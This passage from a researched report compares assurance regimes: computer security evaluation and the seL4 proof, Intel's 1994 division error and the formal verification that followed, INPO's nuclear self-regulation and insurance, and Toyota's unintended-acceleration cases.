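In 1987 a federal committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, a policy known by the slogan "C2 by '92". Most vendors sought C2 ratings for their standard operating systems, and the number of evaluations completed each year at all levels rose from three in 1989 to 17 in 1994. Vendors responded when agencies had to buy rated products, but C2 required no formal proof.

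It also generated a lot of paperwork. Evaluators insisted on design documents even for C2 systems, and vendors hired people to write them for the evaluators rather than for their own developers. When outside researchers began to demonstrate flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. Meushaw and Simard recall in *NetTop Eight Years Later* that in 1999 the most senior advisory board of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of serious weaknesses in the protection of the government's most sensitive systems.

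An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book at about that time. The Orange Book had tied the evidence required for a product to the security functions it offered, so only systems with elaborate functions could reach A1. The Common Criteria separated the two, which allowed a simple device to earn a high assurance rating. This suited smartcard chips, and Lecomte and colleagues report using formal methods to certify several of them in France, Germany and Spain. But version 3.1 of the criteria raised the level at which formal methods were required from 5+ to 6+, on a scale of seven levels.

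Customers also learned little from a rating about what would happen when they connected the product to other equipment. Weissman and Levin surveyed a dozen security products in the mid-2000s that all appeared to satisfy the US rule on evaluation for national security use. Customers needed additional, untrusted code to fit these products into their own systems. In 2014 the US body that ran the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and it limited future evaluations to tests of specific features.

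In 2009 researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian research institute, produced the proof of working code that the Orange Book had left for later. They proved that about 8,700 lines of C code in an operating system kernel called seL4 matched their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools and methods, or around two lines per person per working day. That was no faster than specialists had worked in the early 1980s, though the program was more complex. The developers later put the cost of seL4 at roughly $400 a line, compared with about $1,000 for conventional high-assurance software without such a proof. At $400 a line, the whole kernel cost about $3.5 million, which a defence ministry could easily have paid.

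### What RATP did differently

Matra had a contract for line 14 before it did the work, and the contract required it to use B. The requirement could raise the price or delay the line, but Matra would still have a customer. Digital spent nine years on its product without a committed buyer, and each agency would be free to refuse it once it was ready.

The metro software was also easier to prove correct. It had a narrow purpose, and its basic safety requirements, such as keeping trains apart, were unlikely to change while Matra was writing it. Signalling systems last for decades, so the buyer benefits from the proof for a long time. An operating system has to support whatever its users want to do next, and the computer market changed completely while Digital was developing its kernel. A firmer order from the Pentagon would not have removed that difficulty.

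Both buyers paid for tools, with different results. RATP funded Atelier B for industrial use and later bought a toolkit that let its suppliers keep their normal ways of working. The US military supported several verification systems, but the NSA's computer security centre made developers convert the endorsed ones to run on Multics, an ageing time-sharing system. Export controls then applied to the endorsed tools. Stephen Walker, who had led the Pentagon's computer security programme, complained that the conversions used up everyone's energy without advancing the technology.

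RATP could also enforce its requirements on suppliers. It wrote the contracts, ran the trains and had its own engineers check the software, so the people who understood the evidence worked for the organisation that would suffer from an accident. At the Pentagon, these roles were separate. The NSA's evaluators could deny a computer an A1 rating, but they could not stop another agency from buying it.

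## Microprocessors after Intel's 1994 division error

Intel began proving its arithmetic circuits correct after a rare division error cost it $475 million. No regulator or customer required it to do so, and microprocessors don't need anyone's approval before they go on sale.

### From one professor's email to a recall

Intel released the Pentium in 1993. In May 1994 its own tests showed that the chip occasionally made small errors in division. According to *Intel's $475 million error*, a study of the chip's circuitry, the company thought the fault was trivial and quietly corrected the design.

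Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the same fault that October while working on prime numbers. Three Pentium computers gave the wrong answer for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441, while his older machines got it right. According to TechRadar's *Pentium FDIV* (2014), he discovered the error on 19 October and reported it to Intel five days later. Intel's support staff dismissed his report, so on 30 October he wrote to magazines and other contacts. MathWorks recounts that Terje Mathisen, in Norway, had confirmed the error and posted a test program online by 3 November.

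Owners had to convince an Intel engineer that they needed the accuracy before the company would replace their chips. They complained online, some threatened a class action, and CNN reported the story on 22 November. Intel said a typical user would meet the error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a competing processor, said it would happen once every 24 days.

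The two companies disagreed so widely because the error rate depends on which numbers people divide. With random numbers, about one division in 9 billion goes wrong. At that rate, Intel's figure corresponds to about 900 divisions a day. But Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, found much higher rates with less random data. When he subtracted a millionth from small whole numbers and divided the results, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. *Intel's $475 million error* calls IBM's choice of numbers contrived and mostly accepts Intel's analysis, because Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the fault in actual use.

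On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. A week later Intel offered to replace every faulty chip and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

### Five missing entries in a table

The Pentium divides one digit at a time, much as people do on paper, but it works in base 4 and looks up each digit in a table. Digits can be negative, so a later digit can correct an earlier one that was slightly too large, just as 30 − 1 makes 29. Since the first guess can be slightly off, the table uses only the leading bits of the divisor and the remainder. Five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 when they should have held 2.

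If the remainder is p, the divisor d and the chosen digit q, the next remainder is

p′ = 4(p − qd)

The method works as long as p′ stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. Suppose p is just below 8d/3. If q is 2, p′ is also just below 8d/3 and the division can continue. If q is 0, p′ is almost 32d/3, about four times the limit, and later digits cannot correct the error.

The engineer Tim Coe found one of the worst cases. The correct answer to 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is 1.33382045, but a faulty Pentium gave 1.33373907. Multiplying that answer by the divisor gives about 4,195,579, which is 256 less than the original number.

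Tests were unlikely to find the five entries in 2,048 quickly, because a division reaches them only after an unlikely run of intermediate results. Pratt calculated that a Pentium doing nothing but random divisions would take 75 minutes to make one error. Tests designed to exercise every part of the chip would not have helped either, because engineers will not write a test for an entry they believe a division can never reach.

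A proof would have had to show that every entry a division can reach keeps p′ within its limits, and it would have failed at those five entries. It would also have had to cover the table on the actual chip. Intel said a script had dropped entries while transferring the table, and a proof of the division method alone would have missed that mistake. *Intel's $475 million error* disputes Intel's explanation. A microscope showed that 16 entries were missing from the chip, 11 of them harmlessly, in a pattern that matches a miscalculated boundary.

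Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, gave a third account, in which testers trusted the engineers' faulty proof. His account is probably wrong, because it says the Pentium inherited its table from the earlier 486 chip, which had no such table. Pratt still drew a similar lesson. He thought proofs checked by hand were worse than useless because they make people less likely to ask for machine-checked ones.

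### AMD checks its own division

Intel's competitor AMD was developing its first Pentium-class chip, the K5, when the Pentium error made headlines, and it still had time to fix any mistakes before manufacture. In May 1995 AMD hired Computational Logic, a small Texas firm, to prove the K5's division correct. AMD could not ask outside mathematicians to review the method because it was a trade secret.

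The proof of the K5's division took nine weeks, with one person working on it full time, and used more than 1,600 definitions and intermediate results. Brock, Kaufmann and Moore report in *ACL2 Theorems about Commercial Microprocessors* that it revealed no errors in the division. When David Russinoff then tried to prove the K5's square root correct, he found a bug that testing had missed.

The K5 performed division with microcode, a low-level program stored in the chip. The proof covered that program but assumed that the circuits for adding and multiplying worked. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998) also report in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* that AMD tested special inputs such as infinity exhaustively instead of covering them in the proof. The K5 had a lookup table too, and the proof program checked all 128 entries in about a hundredth of a second.

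A later AMD processor, the K7, did division directly in hardware, so its proof had to cover operations on individual bits. Russinoff's *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance* describes some 250 definitions and 3,000 intermediate results covering multiplication, division and square root. Early attempts at the proof exposed two design flaws that about 80 million tests had not caught. AMD went on to apply the method to the arithmetic units of a series of processors. But *Formal Verif. At AMD.. then and now.. ACL2 or not*, a later talk by the AMD engineer Sumners, shows that this kind of proof was still used mainly for floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions and very large numbers.

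### Intel replaces tests with proof

Intel started using formal verification in 1996. McLellan (2019), in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, writes that after the Pentium error management said "don't ever let this happen again". The account is secondhand and was published more than 20 years later on the blog of a company that sells verification tools, but Intel's own engineers also date the effort from 1994.

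Intel's first proofs, for the Pentium Pro, were a research project. With the Pentium 4, Intel moved the work into product development, and with the Core 2 it began to cut back testing of behaviour that the proofs also covered. It took the largest step with the Core i7, making proof the main check on the part of the chip that carries out calculations. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes this change. Intel kept some simpler tests but dropped the usual campaign of random tests aimed at every situation engineers could think of.

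Their main technique was symbolic simulation, which feeds the circuit variables instead of particular numbers and produces a formula for the output. One run can therefore cover every possible input. Testing each input separately is impractical because some instructions take two 80-bit numbers, which gives 2¹⁶⁰ possible pairs. Simulating a whole chip is also slow. All the simulation that Intel ran on a large server farm before manufacture covered only a few minutes of the finished processor's running time.

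The project covered more than 2,700 microinstructions, the basic steps into which a processor breaks its work, and took about 20 person-years. Designing a new processor took more than 500 engineers two to three years, so the proof accounted for at most 2% of the total engineering time. The verification team was about as large as a testing team would have been, or slightly larger.

Three bugs still reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other major part of the processor, and Intel fixed them before full production. Tests of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs should have found. In three of the five cases the specification was wrong, and in the other two the engineers had not finished the relevant proof in time.

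Kaivola and colleagues also explain why proof had spread slowly at Intel. When engineers add proof to a full testing programme, the tests find most of the bugs and get the credit. The few that remain occur in obscure cases, and only a thorough and expensive proof will find them. Projects therefore used proof only where a missed error would be especially visible and costly. When proof replaced the tests, as it had at Airbus, it was no longer judged only on the bugs they missed. Intel could make this change only after a decade of building tools and reusable proofs.

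### Did the recall cause the change?

The timing and the choice of target suggest that the division error led AMD and Intel to adopt formal verification. AMD hired specialists in formal proof within five months of the recall, Intel began the following year, and both started with the kind of arithmetic that had failed. In the talk *Formal Verification at Intel*, Harrison (2003), one of the company's verification specialists, gave the cost of the Pentium error as a reason for Intel's interest and warned that new products now reached large sales much faster.

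Verification also made financial sense for Intel. If a verification engineer cost $500,000 a year, a generous assumption, 20 person-years would cost $10 million. Even without any saving on tests, that would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of another $475 million recall by about two percentage points. Intel could also pay for a recall in full, unlike the judgment-proof firm in the earlier worked example.

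But companies were already trying proof before Nicely's email. Inmos had used it on a floating-point unit in the 1980s. Motorola worked with Computational Logic for 31 months on a signal processor, and since Brock and colleagues published the results in 1996, that project must have begun before the Pentium error became public. Better tools would probably have brought some proof into chip design without the recall. Demand from chipmakers also advanced the tools. A respected numerical analyst had told Brock and colleagues that nobody could hope to check floating-point error analysis by machine, and AMD's contract gave them the chance to show otherwise.

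Harrison's *Floating-point verification* gives three reasons why hardware firms use proof more than software firms do: hardware designs are more modular, computers can do more of the proof unaided, and manufacturers often cannot patch a faulty chip. All three were true before 1994, so they are better at explaining why proof suited the industry than why firms adopted it when they did. Intel had also begun to make its chips easier to patch. The Pentium Pro of 1995 could load small corrections to its microcode at start-up. Intel had built this feature for debugging, but after the recall it came to value the feature for repairs. Intel went on to do more proof, even though easier patching should have weakened the case for it.

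Intel's main expense was replacing chips it had already sold. That expense explains more about why chipmakers pay for assurance than the price of a new mask, the pattern from which a factory prints a chip. TechRadar reports that Intel corrected the fault in the next regular revision, when it would have been changing masks anyway.

A clear specification probably did more to determine where engineers adopted proof. The international standard IEEE 754 had defined the correct result of a floating-point division since 1985, so engineers did not have to argue about what to prove. Proof could also improve the product. While verifying division for Intel's Itanium processor, Harrison's team noticed that a published theorem had stronger assumptions than necessary, which let them design more efficient methods.

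The recall is therefore the best explanation for when Intel and AMD committed money to proving arithmetic, while the standard and the tools explain why the work succeeded. The financial loss that prompted this spending had little to do with the harm the fault did. Intel had known about the error for months and seen no reason to do more than correct later chips. It agreed to the recall when owners could reproduce the error on their own computers and a major customer stopped shipping products containing the chip. An equally serious fault that was harder to demonstrate might have cost Intel almost nothing.

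### Failures outside the proofs

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses that let a program read data it should not see. To save time, processors predict which instructions will come next and start them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the abandoned work leaves traces in its fast memory. An attacker can work out secret data from those traces by timing later operations. The processor's arithmetic could still meet its specification, which covered results but not timing. McLellan notes that the problem had gone unnoticed for 20 years in processors from many makers.

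Intel's verification engineers then used their existing tools to check security. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) looked for data leaking out of the same part of the chip that the Core i7 team had verified. About a tenth of the roughly 2,000 operations they examined had no fully defined result, for example after a division by zero, so they had no complete specification to prove the output against. Instead, they used symbolic simulation to list every input that could affect the output, and searched the list for data that should not affect it. In six to eight weeks they found several previously unknown possible leaks, and 2.2% of the operations failed the check. This method needs no complete specification, but someone still has to decide which data look suspicious.

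Proofs about a chip's logic also assume that the physical chip behaves like the model. Harrison (2012), in *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel*, gave the example of memory chips that failed in 1978 because their packaging was slightly radioactive. The packaging factory was downstream from the waste of an old uranium mine. Harrison thought good engineering practice had such physical problems under control.

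In 2024, however, many owners of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation Core desktop processors reported crashes. Intel traced them to a circuit that aged too quickly under high voltage and heat, and found that its microcode had sometimes requested too much voltage. A proof could not have predicted this failure without a model of how the circuit wears out. Intel extended the warranty by two years but did not recall the processors. It also issued microcode updates, which could not repair chips that were already damaged.

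## American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The cost of Intel's division error fell mainly on Intel, but an accident at one nuclear plant can hurt every company that runs a nuclear plant. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident did little harm to the public, and insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied nuclear power as a possible model for oil companies, concluded that the reaction to the accident had kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

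### Why utilities began to police one another

Every American nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. After one company's accident, the public can press the NRC to tighten its rules for every plant, so careful operators have good reason to worry about careless ones. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the industry came to act on that worry. Before 1979 each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", and many had run their reactors much as they ran coal-fired stations, with little sense of the greater danger.

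A presidential commission on the accident warned that meeting government rules does not guarantee safety, and told the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees points out that they also hoped to avoid stricter regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### Inspections, grades and premiums

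By 2010 INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest came for that one inspection, always from a company other than the one under review. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and took another week or two to write and review its report. Inspectors watched crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at how managers dealt with known problems. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

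INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. In a report on safety at nuclear workplaces, StoneTurn draws on Rees and calls this "management by embarrassment". When plant managers resisted its advice, INPO also appealed directly to their chief executives.

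Poor grades caused embarrassment only within the industry, because INPO kept them from the public. It alerted the NRC to serious problems but argued that plant staff would speak less freely if the grades were published. It fought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep its assessments private. In 1985 a review by industry leaders recommended naming the best and worst plants, the only one of its recommendations that the industry rejected. StoneTurn thinks publication would have made INPO more powerful.

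INPO's grades also affected what operators paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) covers an operator's own losses, such as damage to the plant and the cost of decontamination. It is a mutual insurer, owned by the firms it insures, so they pay for one another's accidents. NEIL could see the grades and charged better plants less, which can limit moral hazard. Trout proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI developers too.

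NEIL also required operators to belong to INPO or to show that they had equivalent oversight, and no operator had ever left INPO. One that left without equivalent oversight would have risked losing its NEIL cover. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must now carry at least $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and only NEIL sells it. An operator that lost this cover would break federal rules unless it found another insurer.

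INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors then operating. That figure excludes what the utilities spent acting on its findings.

### Peach Bottom

INPO could inspect its members, but the case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that it could do little by itself to penalise them. The main record of the case is a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. Austin, an executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988).

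INPO's inspectors found declining standards at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, and INPO sent another team. The NRC was also criticising the company's management. In October 1986 INPO improved the grade to 4.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room crews more professional. The operators resented them. Witnesses later told the company's investigators that operators had played video games and held rubber band fights in the control room, and that once everyone there had been asleep. The engineers complained to management without success, then went to the NRC.

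The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency learned of the sleeping operators on 24 March 1987. A week later it ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. The oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting this order, but the NRC's notice and Pate's letter suggest that the engineers' tip was the immediate cause. By then, Peach Bottom had operated for 15 months after receiving INPO's lowest grade. NEIL, an insurer, had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's reports on the plant, but this had not stopped the decline either.

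INPO gained more influence once the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant. It formed a panel of industry advisers, who told the company's executives that they were failing to accept responsibility. The executives then told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant, but the commissioners didn't accept that explanation. In January 1988 Pate told the board that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He complained that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable, and asked the company to show his letter to NEIL, the NRC and the plant's co-owners.

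In March the company announced that its chairman and chief executive would retire, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). It also named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations. The NRC let the plant reopen two years after closing it. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost of the closure to the company at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine. The closure cost about 200 times as much as the fine, which was the largest the NRC had imposed until then.

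### Who pays when the public is harmed

NEIL covers damage to the operator's own plant. For harm to the public, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets up a separate system, which pays in layers. These are the sums in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
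| Second | All operators, up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | All operators, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Beyond the cap | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

The industry's liability for one accident is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. Operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full second layer would take over six years. In return for the cap, the owner must accept all liability for harm to the public and, after a severe release, give up most of its legal defences. Three Mile Island remains the largest case, and no accident has used up the first layer.

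American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurance companies, sells the first layer of coverage. A site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for it.

### Does the cap make operators careless?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares operators part of the cost of the worst accidents and lowers what they pay for insurance. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan have caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service puts the cap at $47.8 billion for a similar accident at three American reactors on one site.

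Sharing payments may weaken the incentive to take care more than the cap does. Suppose one reactor causes $10 billion of harm. The first layer covers $0.5 billion, and the owners of 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. A company that owns only the reactor at fault pays no more than a company whose one reactor had no part in the accident. Under ordinary strict liability, the company at fault could lose everything it had. The cap affects only accidents that cause more than about $16 billion of harm, which many operators probably could not pay for anyway.

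Supporters of the Act reply that it gives victims a secure source of money, perhaps sooner than a normal lawsuit would, at little cost to taxpayers. That is a good argument about compensation, but it doesn't address the worry that operators will take less care. Reddy addresses this more directly in an online essay, arguing that the shared payments give every operator a stake in the others' safety and that INPO emerged partly for this reason. The payments probably do strengthen that interest, but the most an operator could owe for another operator's accident is about $166 million per reactor, less than Philadelphia Electric lost when its plant was closed without an accident.

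The best reason to expect operators to be careful despite the liability cap is that most failures that endanger outsiders, such as a meltdown, would also ruin the operator's plant. The Act does not limit that loss. NEIL's insurance reduces it, so NEIL needs to know how well each plant is run.

### What happened to safety

INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission in 2010 that a typical reactor had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the 1980s, and that the average reactor now had no such shutdowns. His figures, reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, also show that workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. Most unplanned shutdowns begin with an emergency stop, which strains the equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996, *Learning by Accident*).

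Shutdowns also cost money, since a stopped reactor sells no electricity, so operators would have wanted fewer of them even if they had not cared about the safety of people nearby. Over the same period, output rose from about 63% of the maximum possible to 91%.

When electricity markets opened to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which offered a test of whether the profit motive helps or harms safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the others and found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. A summary published by LSE (2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less exposure of workers to radiation. The estimates were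 imprecise because such events are rare.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected several problems with the data and methods in this line of research. The estimated effect of the sales on emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis left out 2008 and 2009. The case that private ownership improved safety is therefore weak, at least on that measure, but neither study found the decline in safety that policymakers had feared.

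INPO's own contribution is even harder to isolate. The NRC also became much stricter after Three Mile Island, and every operator answered to both bodies, so no group of plants was overseen by only one. StoneTurn reports that the NRC spent about $800 million a year on reactor safety, roughly eight times INPO's whole budget, and kept inspectors permanently at every plant.

Some plants deteriorated despite oversight. At Millstone in Connecticut, safety problems built up for years because workers feared retaliation if they reported them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a campaigning group that has long criticised the industry, repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the owner in the 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined it $2.1 million, then a record. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to disaster, and later reviews concluded that both the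 operator and the NRC had failed to follow established procedures.

### Why it worked for reactors

The industry was small enough for its chief executives to meet in one room, where each could see how the others were doing. It also used only a few reactor designs, so a lesson from one plant was useful at many others. Offshore drilling has many more companies and more varied equipment. Michael Bromwich, who regulated it after the 2010 spill, warned that oil firms might not let inspectors from rival companies see their confidential technology.

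In 1979 American utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so they could help a struggling plant without losing customers to it. The lack of competition may have mattered more for founding INPO than for keeping it going, because by 2010 many reactors belonged to companies that competed to sell power, and all the operators were still members.

INPO also stayed out of politics. Its chief executive told the oil spill commission that INPO could not legally advocate for nuclear power. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, both wrote safety standards for drilling and lobbied against regulation. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator".

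Before 1979 the nuclear industry was already small, technically similar and largely free of rivalry, but it had founded nothing like INPO. The shared danger became obvious only after the accident, and the NRC's power to close plants then made it hard to ignore. Electric utilities did much worse at policing themselves over coal ash, the toxic waste from their coal-fired stations. They opposed regulation and adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the federal environmental agency held back from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and spilled more than a billion gallons of the ash.

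## Car safety and car software: liability without prior approval

American carmakers certify their own cars, whereas a nuclear plant needs a licence and an airliner needs a certificate from a regulator. A car company declares that a new model meets federal safety standards and starts selling it. Most of the legal pressure on the company comes after the sale. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tests some models already on the market, investigates complaints and can order a recall, and people hurt in a crash can sue.

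### Ford's 1956 seat belts

In the mid-1950s there were no federal standards for cars, so doctors and safety researchers could only appeal to the manufacturers. Researchers at Cornell University found that being thrown from the car in a crash more than doubled the risk of significant injury, though many motorists believed it would save them.

Ford made safety a selling point for its 1956 models. It offered seat belts as a $9 option, according to *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, The Henry Ford museum's note on a sales catalogue. General Motors disputed the value of belts and tried to discourage their adoption. Ford soon dropped the safety campaign, and many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

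Ronan (1979) disagreed in *Seat Belts*, a study for NHTSA, because one in seven buyers had ordered belts, far more than Ford expected. The Henry Ford notes that the campaign did not increase car sales. Both accounts can be right, because some customers would pay $9 for a belt, but few seem to have chosen a Ford because it offered one. Ronan thinks Ford's retreat delayed action on car safety for almost a decade and may have helped bring about federal regulation.

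### Federal rules and crash ratings

In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set minimum safety standards for cars and to order recalls. Seat belts became compulsory in new cars in 1968, whether or not buyers wanted to pay for them. As the National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* explains, the standards specify how a car must perform and leave the design to the maker. The standard for accelerators, for example, requires the engine of an ordinary car to return to idle within one second after the driver releases the pedal, except in extreme cold.

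NHTSA began publishing crash-test ratings in 1979. Buyers cannot tell how a car will perform in a crash by looking at it, so the ratings gave carmakers a reason to compete on safety. The Center for Auto Safety (2021), a campaign group, praised the ratings to Congress as the greatest market-based safety programme in automotive history, but complained that almost every new car in the United States now gets top marks. A carmaker gains little from a safer design once its rivals have the same rating.

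About 18,000 fewer people died on American roads in 2010 than in 1980, although traffic had almost doubled. Safer cars were only part of the reason. Better roads and stricter laws on drink-driving and seat belt use also helped. From 1995, American road deaths fell by about 20%, compared with 40% in Britain and more than 50% in France, where governments did more to curb dangerous driving.

Federal rules adapted slowly to software. NHTSA wrote the accelerator standard in 1972, when a mechanical linkage joined the pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls the engine's air supply. In 1997 manufacturers told the agency that no safety problem justified applying the standard to electronic controls. NHTSA proposed a version for electronics in 2002 but withdrew it two years later to do more research on test methods. By then Toyota had replaced the linkage in its Camry with sensors, a motor and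 software.

### Toyota's mats and pedals

In August 2009 a Lexus made by Toyota crashed at high speed in San Diego, killing the family of four inside. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator. Toyota's engineers had found in 2007 that the design of certain models made this more likely, but the company did not tell NHTSA and negotiated a recall that covered 55,000 mats but no cars. Employees congratulated themselves on avoiding a pedal recall that might have cost more than $100 million.

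Toyota then required at least 10 millimetres between a fully pressed pedal and the floor, but only in models due for a complete redesign. The Lexus in the San Diego crash did not meet this standard. Toyota also knew that some of its pedals contained a plastic that could make them stick. It changed the pedals in Europe in 2009, but in October it cancelled the same change in the United States. Staff passed on the cancellation orally so that NHTSA would not find out. Toyota recalled the affected cars in early 2010.

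This history comes from *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. In 2014 Toyota admitted misleading the public about both faults and paid $1.2 billion under an agreement to defer the criminal charge. NHTSA had separately imposed more than $66 million in civil penalties. The criminal penalty alone was about 12 times what employees thought the company had saved in 2007.

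Both faults were mechanical, and Toyota was charged with deceiving customers. The agreement required an independent monitor to review Toyota's safety statements and its reporting of defects. It gave the company a strong reason to disclose faults, but did not require it to change how it developed software.

### NASA looks for an electronic cause

Many drivers reported sudden acceleration that floor mats and sticking pedals did not seem to explain. NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronics could be responsible. NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. They concluded in *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) that the electronics were unlikely to have caused the large throttle openings drivers had described. They also noticed that complaints rose with publicity, and did not generally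 rise when Toyota introduced electronic throttles.

The engineers cautioned that failing to find an electronic cause did not prove there was none. They said the car could accelerate without the driver if both pedal sensors failed in a precise combination that looked like a driver pressing the pedal, or if the main processor malfunctioned without the monitoring system detecting it. In one pedal, they found that a tin whisker, a hair-like growth of metal, had short-circuited the two sensor signals. A specific second fault could then, in theory, have made the car accelerate.

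NASA did not assess how Toyota had managed safety while designing the system. It recommended that NHTSA consider the controls used for safety-critical functions in railways, aerospace and medicine.

### What the Oklahoma jury heard

In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. When the resulting lawsuit went to trial in October 2013, the plaintiffs' experts focused on how Toyota had built the car's software. Much of the argument appears in the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013).

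Philip Koopman, a computer engineer testifying for the plaintiffs, told the jury that the throttle control had a single point of failure. Its two chips shared a component that converted sensor voltages into numbers, so one fault could give both of them wrong readings. In the design he considered safe, two computers have separate inputs and compare them. If one reads the pedal at 16 degrees and the other at 30, they shut the system down.

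Koopman also compared Toyota's methods with guidelines published in 1995 by MISRA, a motor industry body. He said Toyota could use another standard if it was about as good, but he thought it had not done so. Toyota had no mathematical specifications and had reviewed only some of the software. A supplier, Denso, did the low-level design, and a 2007 Toyota document marked several kinds of software inspection "no knowledge at Toyota".

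The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety consultancy. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that this was the first jury to blame the electronics, and that Toyota settled before sunrise the next day. The jury had not yet decided on punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

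Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' other software expert, said in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that an earlier round of expert reports had led to a billion-dollar settlement of owners' economic losses. He also said that no previous jury had heard evidence of software defects, so Toyota's earlier court victories had not tested whether its software was defective.

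### Why the cause is still disputed

NASA looked for a defect that could explain the complaints and did not find one. The jury had to decide only whether faulty software had probably caused one crash, and it heard that Toyota had skipped practices meant to catch such faults. Skipping them makes a fault more likely but doesn't show that one caused the crash.

Physical evidence is unlikely to show whether software caused a crash. NASA found no way to recover what the software had been doing before an incident, and a corrupted value in memory can disappear when the computer restarts. In a national sample of crashes from 2005 to 2007, investigators assigned the critical reason to the driver in about 95% of cases and to the vehicle in about 2%. They could easily attribute a software fault that left no trace to the driver.

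Some engineers suspected that publicity had spread the complaints. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, the safety specialist Ladkin (2013) replied that Bookout's crash came before the main wave of reports. Safety Research & Strategies had criticised NASA for failing to pursue weaknesses it found in the design. But Koopman's demand for two independent computers was probably stricter than normal practice, since, according to the National Academies, carmakers fully duplicated only certain features that must always work, such as brakes.

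The electronics probably do not explain most of the complaints, given when they were made. They may still have caused the Oklahoma crash.

### ISO 26262 and its four levels

In November 2011 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 26262, a voluntary standard for the safety of car electronics and software. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard from the 1990s. Engineers score each hazard on three scales:

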